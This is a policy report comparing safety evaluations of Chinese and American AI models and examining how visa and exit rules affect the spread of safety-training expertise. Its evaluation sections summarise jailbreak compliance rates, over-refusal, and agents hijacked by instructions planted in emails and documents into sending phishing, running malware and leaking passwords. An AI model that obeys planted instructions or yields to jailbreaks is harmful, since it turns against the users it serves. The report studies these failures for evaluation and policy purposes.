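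Moonshot's Kimi K3 behaved in much the same way. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and the American centre, reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network. It completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. To measure ability, the evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show which models are more willing to refuse.

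GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

Chinese models do better in other tests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) covers ten models in seven languages, and includes an audit of their responses to harmful requests when they didn't call a tool, such as a search. About 1.4% of 1,540 such responses in English were harmful, and 1.5% of 996 in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B gave no such harmful responses in any language. Google's Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model of similar size, gave them 1.7% to 24.5% of the time depending on the language, most often in Igbo. However, Qwen gave harmful answers after calling a tool.

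A low rate of harm can also mean that a model didn't understand the question. In the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, misunderstandings and deflections about language outnumbered refusals by more than three to one.

*ELBench* (2026), a test of models for use in education, reports the largest gap in favour of Chinese models. They scored 94.7% to 99.7% on questions they should refuse, while the American models scored 39.5% to 50.4%. Some of these questions concern region-specific harms and others universal ones, and the gap differed between the two. If it was wider on the regional questions, the extra gap would reflect whose rules the test applied rather than how carefully each company had trained its model. All the models answered nearly all the legitimate questions, so the Chinese models didn't get their high scores by refusing everything.

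Chinese models also differ a great deal from one another. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares four of them on Chinese-language questions, some plain and some reworded to get around safeguards. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers 23.6% of the time in a test of 9,415 samples. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 gave substantially fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5. They also refused more often than DeepSeek, including when they probably didn't need to, but refusals alone don't explain the ranking. DeepSeek refused only 11.9% of the time, so most of its safe answers were not refusals.

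### Jailbreaks

The best-known figures on jailbreaks are more than a year old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, all of which DeepSeek has since replaced.

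GLM-5.2 did considerably better in July 2026. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and counted only the most effective one, and GLM-5.2 still refused most of the cyber requests. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so the answers it did give could be less useful to an attacker. CAISI called the model "moderately robust" and potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. The two evaluations may have used different requests, so the results don't measure how much Chinese models improved between them.

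A model that refuses a plain request may still comply with a disguised one. In *ELBench*, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on resistance to manipulation and Claude 90.2%, even though they had refused the fewest plain questions. Several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%. American models are also vulnerable. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes weaknesses in the misuse safeguards of every system the institute tested, though some were much harder to get past than others.

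### Agents that obey the wrong person

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent then reads and follows. According to CAISI, a hijacked agent might, for example, steal the user's data or download malicious code.

In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents followed the instructions, because it would be the same if the rates were 12% and 1% or 84% and 7%.

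CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 public attacks, using four malicious tasks and hiding the attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the attacks worked. CAISI then used software that searched for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The second test probably better predicts how the model would handle a determined attacker, since a developer can train its model against attacks that are already public. But it covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs.

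### Political questions

Chinese models also avoid or slant answers for political reasons. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site.

In November 2025, CAISI used a larger set of questions to test Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On average, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it was about as censored as R1-0528. The languages may differ because Moonshot did most of its political training in Chinese, or because the Chinese text the model learned from was already one-sided.

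*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tried to separate the effects of language and subject on how models rate people's conduct. It compared 600 ratings by DeepSeek with 2,400 by Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok, each scoring how acceptable the conduct in a scenario was from 1 to 5. DeepSeek differed most from the Western models when the language was Mandarin and the scenario involved institutional issues such as corruption. It differed less on other subjects in Mandarin and on institutional issues in English, so neither language nor subject alone can explain the difference.

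The effect was modest, at 0.158 on a scale from 0, where neither group's ratings tend to be higher, to 1, where the two groups' ratings don't overlap. If there were no ties, a random rating from the higher-rated group would exceed one from the other group about 58% of the time. The researchers think political moderation is the cause, which fits Kimi's results, but they describe this part of the study as exploratory.

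More recently, the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC) asked Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi Jinping and the Communist Party and to explain what happened on 4 June 1989. According to HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), the model avoided answering. These few questions show that K3 has limits on such subjects, but not how often they apply.

### Chinese monitoring of severe risks

The Beijing consultancy Concordia AI runs the first Chinese platform for tracking catastrophic risks from AI models. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers worldwide and four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control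 had stagnated.

By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed an important threshold. The indices combine what a model can do with how well it is protected, so they can rise just because models become more capable. Concordia also launched a new version of the platform in July, which may account for some of the change. The platform covers developers from several countries, so these trends are not specific to Chinese models.

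### What the safety grades measure

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades companies on safety twice a year. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts, one of them based in Beijing, used 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and three of the areas:

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
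|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | D- | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Zhipu and Alibaba both did better than Meta in "Current harms", the area closest to how models behave. However, only four of the nine indicators in that grade are benchmark results, and the others include watermarking, privacy and military use. On one indicator, companies score higher if they stop users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is hard for anyone who publishes a model's weights.

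The overall grade averages the six areas, so current harms make up only a sixth of it. Much of the rest depends on what a company publishes, and one indicator is whether it answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Zhipu did, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A low overall grade can therefore mean poor safety work or good work that the company has not disclosed.

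The reviewers also thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. Reviewers for the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had praised several practices that Chinese rules require.

### Why the models differ

Despite the gaps, safety training almost certainly reached the Chinese companies, because their models could not have done so well on some tests without it. GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious requests, Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful answers in one multilingual audit, and Chinese models refused nearly everything they were supposed to in *ELBench*.

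More likely, the companies know the method but have put less data and effort into some dangers than others. Two versions of the same DeepSeek model are good evidence for this. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version trained for harder reasoning, gave unsafe answers 11.67% of the time without any jailbreak. The ordinary V3.2 appears to have done so only 0.33% of the time in the same test, compared with 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The percentages would fit a set of 300 questions, with 35 failures for Speciale and one for V3.2. DeepSeek clearly knew how to train both versions for safety, so it probably gave Speciale less safety training or let the extra reasoning training weaken its effects.

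Chinese models do well on subjects where the national standard requires tests, especially political content, and less well on biology and cyberattacks, which the standard doesn't name. In October 2026, three months after the British and American test of K3, Concordia AI reported that Kimi was limiting help with cyber offence, so Moonshot seems to have been able to act once it decided to.

Open weights explain part of the measured gap, because the American models in the safeguard tests had their developers' extra filters and the Chinese models did not. Users removing safeguards does not explain it, since CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Zhipu had published it. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights in 2025. In DeepSeek's own test, its filter had reduced R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks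 by almost as much as the gap CAISI found between R1-0528 and the American models. CAISI's figure of 94% is therefore a fair warning to anyone who downloads the weights, but it may be far too high for someone using DeepSeek's app.

Still, open weights can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen and Gemma are both open and Qwen did much better in the multilingual audit. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open, and if CAISI included it in the jailbreak test, jailbreaks probably seldom worked on it, since TechRepublic gives a range of only 5% to 12% for the American models.

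Evaluators may also choose tests that suit Western models. The US commerce secretary introduced the DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and some of CAISI's questions are private, so outsiders can't check whether they are fair. *ELBench* shows how much rankings depend on the choice of test, because Chinese models do far better on its refusal questions and mostly worse on manipulation.

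But Chinese evaluators have found some of the same weaknesses. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse. More results may come from a programme described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in which a government research institute invited companies to register models for testing in June and July 2026, with certificates to follow. Companies that expect to do badly may not register, so the results could make the industry look safer than it is.

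American models still lead most clearly in resisting manipulation and attacks designed for a particular model. American companies may have knowledge they haven't published, or they may spend more on testing and filters, and these tests can't show which explains the lead. The grades for xAI suggest that access to knowledge is not enough. As an American company, xAI can hire from OpenAI and Google without anyone having to leave the country, yet it got a lower grade for current harms than Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

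### Companies led by returnees

The models from returnee Yang Zhilin's Moonshot don't stand out for safety, although they should if returnees had brought better safety training with them. *Who Judges the Judges?* placed Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek in the weaker pair, and MiniMax and Alibaba in the stronger one. The founders of DeepSeek and MiniMax both trained in China. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, only a month after Zhou Hao arrived from Google DeepMind, so his predecessors had probably done most of the work. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than Kimi K2.6.

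This is very weak evidence against the returnees' influence. A returnee founded only one of the four companies, and that company would have had an even chance of being in the weaker pair if founders made no difference. A founder's education is also a poor indicator of who did the safety training.

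## What visa and security rules do to this channel

The United States mainly restricts which AI researchers can enter and how long they can stay, while China increasingly restricts which ones can leave. Hardly any of these rules mention alignment, but they affect who can learn preference or safety training methods in an American laboratory and later use them in a Chinese one.

### American visas

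By late November 2026, several of the American rules were tied up in court:

| Measure | Whom it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 (2020) | Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to certain institutions | No end date |
| Promise to revoke Chinese student visas (May 2025) | Chinese students in "critical fields", among others | Reversed within weeks |
| Four-year limit on student stays (July 2026) | Most foreign students and exchange visitors | Struck down on 16 November |
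| Limits on internships for course credit (August 2026) | Foreign students | Suspended on 17 November |
| $100,000 payment for H-1B work visas (2025) | Employers hiring from abroad | Extended to September 2027, but a court bars collection |
| $103,265 fee for H-1B visas | Employers seeking almost any new capped visa | Proposed |

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued in May 2020 and Joe Biden left in place, is the rule aimed most directly at Chinese researchers. It keeps out graduate students and visiting researchers who have studied or worked at an institution that supports China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that it could affect 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programs in science and engineering each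 year.

The proclamation restricts visas based on an applicant's institution rather than what they want to study. The government publishes no list of institutions, but most observers assume the proclamation covers Beihang University in Beijing, which has close military ties. Zhihong Shao, lead author of the GRPO paper, earned his first degree there. There is no sign that he wanted an American doctorate, but someone with his background would probably have struggled to get a visa for one.

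In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections. Two weeks later, after trade talks with China, Trump said that Chinese students were welcome, and in August he talked about admitting 600,000. The law ended up unchanged, but a student choosing between Stanford and Tsinghua in early June couldn't have known that it would.

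The four-year limit would have applied to students of all nationalities. Many doctorates take longer, so students would have had to ask the government for an extension partway through. According to The Standard's *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign students, journalists* (2026), the rule would also have barred graduate students from changing their "educational objectives", which might have stopped a physicist from switching to machine learning. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) argued that it couldn't properly monitor so many visitors. News India Times' *Judge Blocks DHS Rule Limiting Foreign Students To Four-Year Stays* (2026) reports that Judge Dennis Saylor wrote in September that the national security argument "borders on the absurd", because it relied on a few incidents that the rule would not have prevented. In November he threw out the whole rule. National Law Review's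 *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026) notes that the government's appeal against his earlier order is still pending.

The internship guidance got less attention but may matter more for alignment. It would have limited one common type of work permission to training required of every student in a degree program, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026). Few computer science doctorates require an internship, yet a summer at Google or OpenAI is one of the few ways a student can see how a company trains its models. Students could have used another scheme, Optional Practical Training, but time used before graduation can reduce what they have left afterward.

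On 18 September, Trump extended the $100,000 payment required with certain petitions for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, in the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). Law360's *1st Circ. Won't Stay Decision Blocking $100K H-1B Visa Fee* reports that a federal judge had already struck down the government's instructions for collecting the payment, and that an appeals court had refused to suspend that ruling. More than 700 petitions had included the payment by September, according to Caldwell's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (2026).

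The 2025 payment applied to people hired from outside the country, so it didn't affect a Chinese student who finished a doctorate at Stanford and joined a company nearby. The proposed fee would affect that student, though Pabian Law (2026) still described it as a proposal in November. A leading AI company could easily afford the fee for someone it badly wanted, but a start-up might hesitate. Universities are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, so they wouldn't pay the proposed fee, although the 2025 payment did apply when they hired from abroad.

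The government now also weights the H-1B lottery by wage level, which favours well-paid applicants and so probably helps AI researchers. Registrations fell by nearly 40% after the change, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*, while the White House reports a 92% fall among the largest outsourcing firms. A reward-model engineer could have a better chance of a visa than before.

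### Export rules and company policies

A researcher who gets a visa may still be barred from seeing some technology. Under long-standing American export rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California counts as an export to China and may need a licence. The rule doesn't apply to green card holders or to published information, so nobody needs a licence to discuss the InstructGPT paper. The controls concentrate on chips and other hardware, and most conversations about keeping PPO stable would probably fall outside them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

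Companies have added restrictions of their own. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and others had tightened their vetting of staff and recruits because of worries about Chinese espionage. OpenAI has also limited which employees can see or discuss sensitive projects. These limits apply to everyone, but they reduce what any one person can take to a new job. They also hinder safety work, because someone testing a model for dangerous behaviour may need to know how colleagues trained it.

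OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, even those based outside China. If Anthropic's counts of fraudulent exchanges are right, the ban made its models harder to reach but didn't stop determined companies.

Such policies can also affect staff. The Yao Shunyu who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind wrote that Anthropic's hostile language about China was about 40% of his reason for leaving. He stayed with a Western developer, but another researcher in his position might have accepted an offer from Beijing.

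### Chinese rules on leaving

China's travel restrictions were initially advisory, with officials telling leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025. By May 2026, some people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to sources cited in Bloomberg's *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, carried by The Straits Times. Before that, some engineers only had to report their plans. Officials choose people by their work's importance to the country rather than by seniority, so a young engineer could need approval.

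According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of certain executives now needed approval too. Prior (2026) writes in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that China has also enacted rules that let officials stop engineers, founders and specialists from leaving. Beijing hasn't confirmed the reports about individual companies, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the restrictions cover.

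The best-known case is Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents. It moved to Singapore in July 2025 and closed its Chinese business. A person close to the company told Lianhe Zaobao that it moved partly because the US government was scrutinising an investment from the American firm Benchmark, and partly because Manus relied on Claude and Anthropic had stopped serving Chinese users. The second reason only loosely matches the timing, because Anthropic banned Chinese-owned companies two months after the move.

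Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion in December 2025. In March 2026, Chinese officials called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country. Neither had been charged, according to a Financial Times report in The Straits Times (*Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*). Regulators believed Manus had harmed the national interest by taking 40 core technical staff and related data abroad. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

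Manus built its agents on other companies' models, so we can learn little about preference training from the case. But it changed what other companies thought they could do. MiroMind, an AI company backed by the Chinese entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao, had arranged for some of its Chinese researchers to work in Japan and Singapore, where it could use foreign computing power. After regulators warned the company in March 2026, Chen separated its Chinese and global businesses, banned them from sharing code and reduced the movement of staff and data between them. Dai Jifeng, a co-founder who also teaches at Tsinghua, reportedly left after opposing the plan to relocate employees.

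Under MiroMind's new rules, an engineer in Singapore can no longer fix a training problem and send the code to Beijing, and fewer engineers can travel there. China's internet regulator is also looking into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their users' requests to Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by InternetUA. If the regulator bans the practice to protect Chinese data, it will restrict a route that Anthropic is also trying to close.

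Travel limits could discourage returns too. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that moves back to China might now be "one way journeys". Someone with a child at school in Seattle may hesitate to take a job that could later stop the whole family from travelling. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers might leave China earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop.

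### Applications, refusals and returns

The figures on students show a fall, but they mostly cover all nationalities and subjects. American universities had a record 1,177,766 international students in 2024–25 (Truthout's *Trump Administration Is Reviving a Visa Rule That Could Disrupt Higher Education*). New international enrolment reportedly fell 17% in 2025 (Mondaq's *The Current Immigration Reality For Academic Institutions*), and an August 2026 forecast put the drop in total international enrolment that autumn at nearly 10%. By early 2026, the State Department had revoked about 8,000 student visas in Trump's second term, equal to less than 1% of international students, so deterrence and delays probably matter more than revocations.

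The number of Chinese students had been falling for years before the 2025 rules. Mint reports that the number of Chinese people living in the United States on education, work and similar visas fell every year from 2022 to 2024. The pandemic, better Chinese universities and worse relations between the two countries could all help explain the decline.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful study that tries to separate the effect of political tension from these other changes. It uses CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese graduate students with others between 2016 and 2019. The Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became only 4% less likely to stay afterwards. In both cases, more of them went to other English-speaking countries.

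Sheehan and Zhuang found a similar pattern for AI, where the main change also seems to be in who comes rather than who stays. Neither study measures the effect of a particular visa rule, and the period Flynn and colleagues studied ended before Proclamation 10043.

Returns have risen as well. China's education ministry counted 535,600 students coming home in 2025, up 29% from 2023. In a LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students abroad, 59% planned to go back after graduating, compared with 38% a year earlier. Yet among 6,700 Chinese citizens who received American research doctorates in the year to June 2024, four out of five intended to stay in the United States. The LinkedIn survey wasn't limited to that country, and plans made before Trump's second term may have changed. None of these figures is specific to AI researchers.

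Some returnees blame visas. Jeff Li, a Microsoft employee with an H-1B, worried that he couldn't get back into the United States if he left, and returned to Beijing in 2021. He also disliked the suburbs of Seattle and wanted to move from engineering into product management. Allen Sun, a headhunter in Beijing, flew to California as soon as Meta announced it would lay off 10% of its staff. Visa trouble and layoffs both make his job easier, and a count of returnees doesn't separate the effects of the two.

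Limits on work visas could also increase training inside China. The economist Britta Glennon found that when American multinationals couldn't get enough H-1B visas, they hired more people abroad, including in China. If a company responds by expanding a laboratory like Microsoft's in Beijing, where Daya Guo trained, it could train more people who never leave China, and a count of returnees would miss them.

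### Restriction and openness

Supporters of tighter rules argue that the United States is training its rivals. In March 2025, John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China, wrote to Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and four other universities that the student visa system had become a "Trojan horse" for Beijing. The same month, Representative Riley Moore introduced a bill to end student visas for all Chinese citizens.

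Neither focused mainly on alignment, but their argument applies to it. Preference training makes a model more useful as well as easier to control, so a returnee who knows how to do it well can help a Chinese developer build a better product. Someone who studied it for safety reasons has much the same knowledge. A government that wants to slow Chinese AI therefore has little reason to make an exception for alignment researchers.

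Alibaba and Zhipu had preference training working by 2023 or early 2024, so keeping a student out in 2027 won't take it away from them. They may still lack the unpublished knowledge that comes from working inside the leading companies, but most foreign students never get near it. Vetting and internal limits on access seem better suited to protecting that knowledge than a rule about who can start a master's degree. However, a student admitted in 2027 could be working on something unpublished at OpenAI by 2033, and supporters of restriction would say that it will be too late to act then.

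Sheehan and Zhuang are among those who favour openness. Of the 87 researchers in their study who stayed, 41 work for American companies and 40 are professors at American universities. They want the government to offer research grants and more certainty about visas. To show how uncertainty affects people, they cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

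Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston reach a similar view in Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), which urges the United States to compete harder for talent because more than half of DeepSeek's authors never left China. Their evidence can support either side. American visa rules don't affect researchers who never left, which weakens the case for restriction. But most of those who spent time in America returned to China, which is Moolenaar's worry.

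*We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an article by two Stanford students in the Stanford Review, says that Chinese graduates of Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon took "the tacit art of doing research" back to Shenzhen. It criticises the rule that applicants for student visas must intend to go home after their studies, because the next graduate to leave could build the next DeepSeek. The article overstates the history, since most of DeepSeek's core contributors trained in China, but its policy argument doesn't depend on that history. If experience matters, the worst outcome for the United States is to train someone for six years and then make it hard for them to stay.

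Hannas, Chang and Chou argue in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (2024) that both sides pay too much attention to where people live. Their example is Gao Huajian, a physicist who spent about 40 years abroad before moving to Tsinghua in 2024. While in America and Germany, he held posts at Chinese institutions, edited Chinese journals and trained more than 20 people who became leading figures in China. Much of his knowledge had therefore reached China before he returned.

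They also question how much China gains from returnees. Among scientists offered a place on a Chinese government programme, those who declined were typically in the top 10% of their peers for publications, and those who accepted were in the top 15%. An earlier study found that recruits published 30% less after moving, while other research found that they published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad. Both findings can be true, because a scientist can publish less than before and still publish more than a colleague who remained a junior researcher in someone else's laboratory.

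They recommend offering Chinese scientists better pay and faster citizenship and no longer prosecuting minor breaches, but also setting clear rules on sharing data and watching for one-sided exchanges. These measures address contact like Gao's. A visa ban would have prevented that contact only by keeping him out of American science for four decades.

### A hundred researchers

The effect of visa restrictions depends heavily on the return rate. Suppose the United States admits 100 Chinese AI researchers and ten go back, as in the Carnegie Endowment's cohort. China gets ten people with American experience. If the United States bars all 100 and they stay in China, China has up to 90 more researchers than it would have had, but none of them has American experience.

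Admission gives China 10 returnees, while the ban leaves it with 100 home-trained researchers. The ban therefore weakens China only if a returnee contributes more than 10 times as much as someone who never left.

Some of those barred would go to Toronto or London instead. If 40 do and a tenth of them later return, China has 60 people who never left and four returnees, or 60 + 4*w*. This is less than 10*w* only when *w* is above 10, so the threshold doesn't change if other countries have the same return rate.

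The United States also loses researchers under a ban. In the Carnegie cohort, 87 stayed in the country. If each of them counts the same as a home-trained researcher in China, a ban improves America's position relative to China only if *w* is more than 18.7.

The Economist's figure of 28% makes the case for restriction look much stronger:

| | 10% return | 28% return |
|---|---|---|
| Returnees if all 100 are admitted | 10 | 28 |
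| Extra researchers in China if all are barred | Up to 90 | Up to 72 |
| Value of *w* above which a ban weakens China | 10 | 3.6 |
| The same, counting the American loss | 18.7 | 6.1 |

The last figure assumes that everyone who doesn't return stays in the United States. The two columns also describe different people. Carnegie followed one group in America over six years, while the Economist's 28% is a snapshot of people with postgraduate degrees from any foreign country. The 28% therefore doesn't show what would happen to the next 100 people given American visas. Neither figure covers the many students who never publish at a leading conference.

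A *w* of four is plausible for someone who has trained models at Google, and even 20 is possible for a founder or research leader. But 20 is implausible as an average, especially now that ByteDance and DeepSeek can supply people with similar experience. A ban on students also can't single out those who will later become founders.

The calculation so far treats everything a returnee knows as a loss to the United States. Knowledge of safety training may be an exception, because Americans could also benefit if Chinese models refuse to help with a biological weapon. Nobody knows what share of returnees work on safety. If it is 5%, ten returnees would include an average of 0.5 safety researchers, and 28 would include 1.4. If it is 20%, the averages would be 2 and 5.6. Barring 100 people would therefore remove very few who could bring safety methods to China, although a company may need only one.

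Researchers who stay in America also contribute to this channel. If 5% of Carnegie's 87 who stayed worked on safety, that would be about four people, and developers in Hangzhou could read anything they published the same day. Some of the 100 would presumably have worked on safety in China if they had been barred from America, but with less contact with the people who developed the methods.

### Sharing safety work whatever the visa rules

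Another group of researchers wants to keep safety separate from the argument over migration. They want scientists to publish methods that make models safer and keep meeting their Chinese counterparts, even if student visas become much harder to get. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Western and Chinese scientists together since 2023. Among the best-known participants are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep-learning pioneer, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. Yao had a long career in America before he moved to Tsinghua, and he gave up his US citizenship in 2016, so even these meetings rely partly on people who have migrated between China and the West.

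Some evidence already suggests that it can work. DeepSeek tested R1 on foreign safety benchmarks and Moonshot used an American red-teaming tool, and neither needed a visa to do so. A new test of whether models help with biological weapons could spread the same way. It would be more valuable than another paper on reinforcement learning, because Chinese models do less well on biology and cyberattacks than on subjects that the national standard covers.

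Deciding what counts as safety is difficult. DPO can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but it can also make a better coding assistant. A red-teaming method can help an attacker as well as a developer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest starting with shared protocols and ways to verify what an AI developer is doing. These are useful to both countries and should reveal less about how to build a stronger model. But they leave out much of the practical knowledge about training that a company would need to make its model refuse reliably.

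Supporters of restriction could also argue that publishing a method doesn't make anyone use it. DeepSeek had a working filter for R1, but people who downloaded the weights didn't get it. This is a good reason not to expect too much from publication, but a weaker reason to withhold safety work, because a company can't use a method it doesn't have, even when its government tells it to.

Exchanges also depend partly on travel rules. NeurIPS added a second venue in Mexico City in 2025, partly because of problems with American visas. A DeepSeek engineer may now need permission from Beijing to attend either venue. Online meetings avoid both problems, but people are less likely to talk about a failed training run on a recorded call than over dinner.

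### How each policy affects the routes

The main policies work on different routes, and several have side effects on others:

| Policy | People | Papers, code and data | Open weights and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar Chinese students | Fewer returnees later, more researchers trained in China | Fewer Chinese authors publishing from America | Almost no effect |
| Make work visas harder to get | May send experienced staff home | Little direct effect | Almost no effect |
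| Limit publication | Makes each returnee more valuable | Slows new methods, including safety methods | Little direct effect |
| Limit American open weights | Little direct effect | Less for researchers to study | Small effect, given the strength of Chinese models |
| Ban Chinese-owned customers | May alienate some staff | Almost no effect | Makes distillation costlier, if companies obey or get caught |
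| Hold safety exchanges | Contact without migration | Draws attention to safety work | Almost no effect |

Limits on American open weights would have mattered more in 2023, when many Chinese companies were building on Llama. They would have little effect now on a company that already has Alibaba's Qwen, and might leave American students even more dependent on it. The Stanford Review writers took a reinforcement learning course taught by Chelsea Finn, whose laboratory helped develop DPO, and found that the only models they could use for their final projects were Alibaba's.

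Publication limits could slow the spread of a new method much more, at least for a while. But they would also raise *w*, because a laboratory's former staff may be the only source for what it no longer publishes. The big American developers have published less about training since GPT-4, so visa and hiring decisions about their experienced staff probably matter more now than when Alibaba was building its first reward model.

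The difference between student and work visas therefore matters. Barring a student keeps out someone who doesn't yet know anything confidential and would probably have stayed. Refusing a work visa to someone who has spent three years on Gemini's post-training leaves that person looking for a job abroad, with Chinese headhunters offering to match a Silicon Valley salary.
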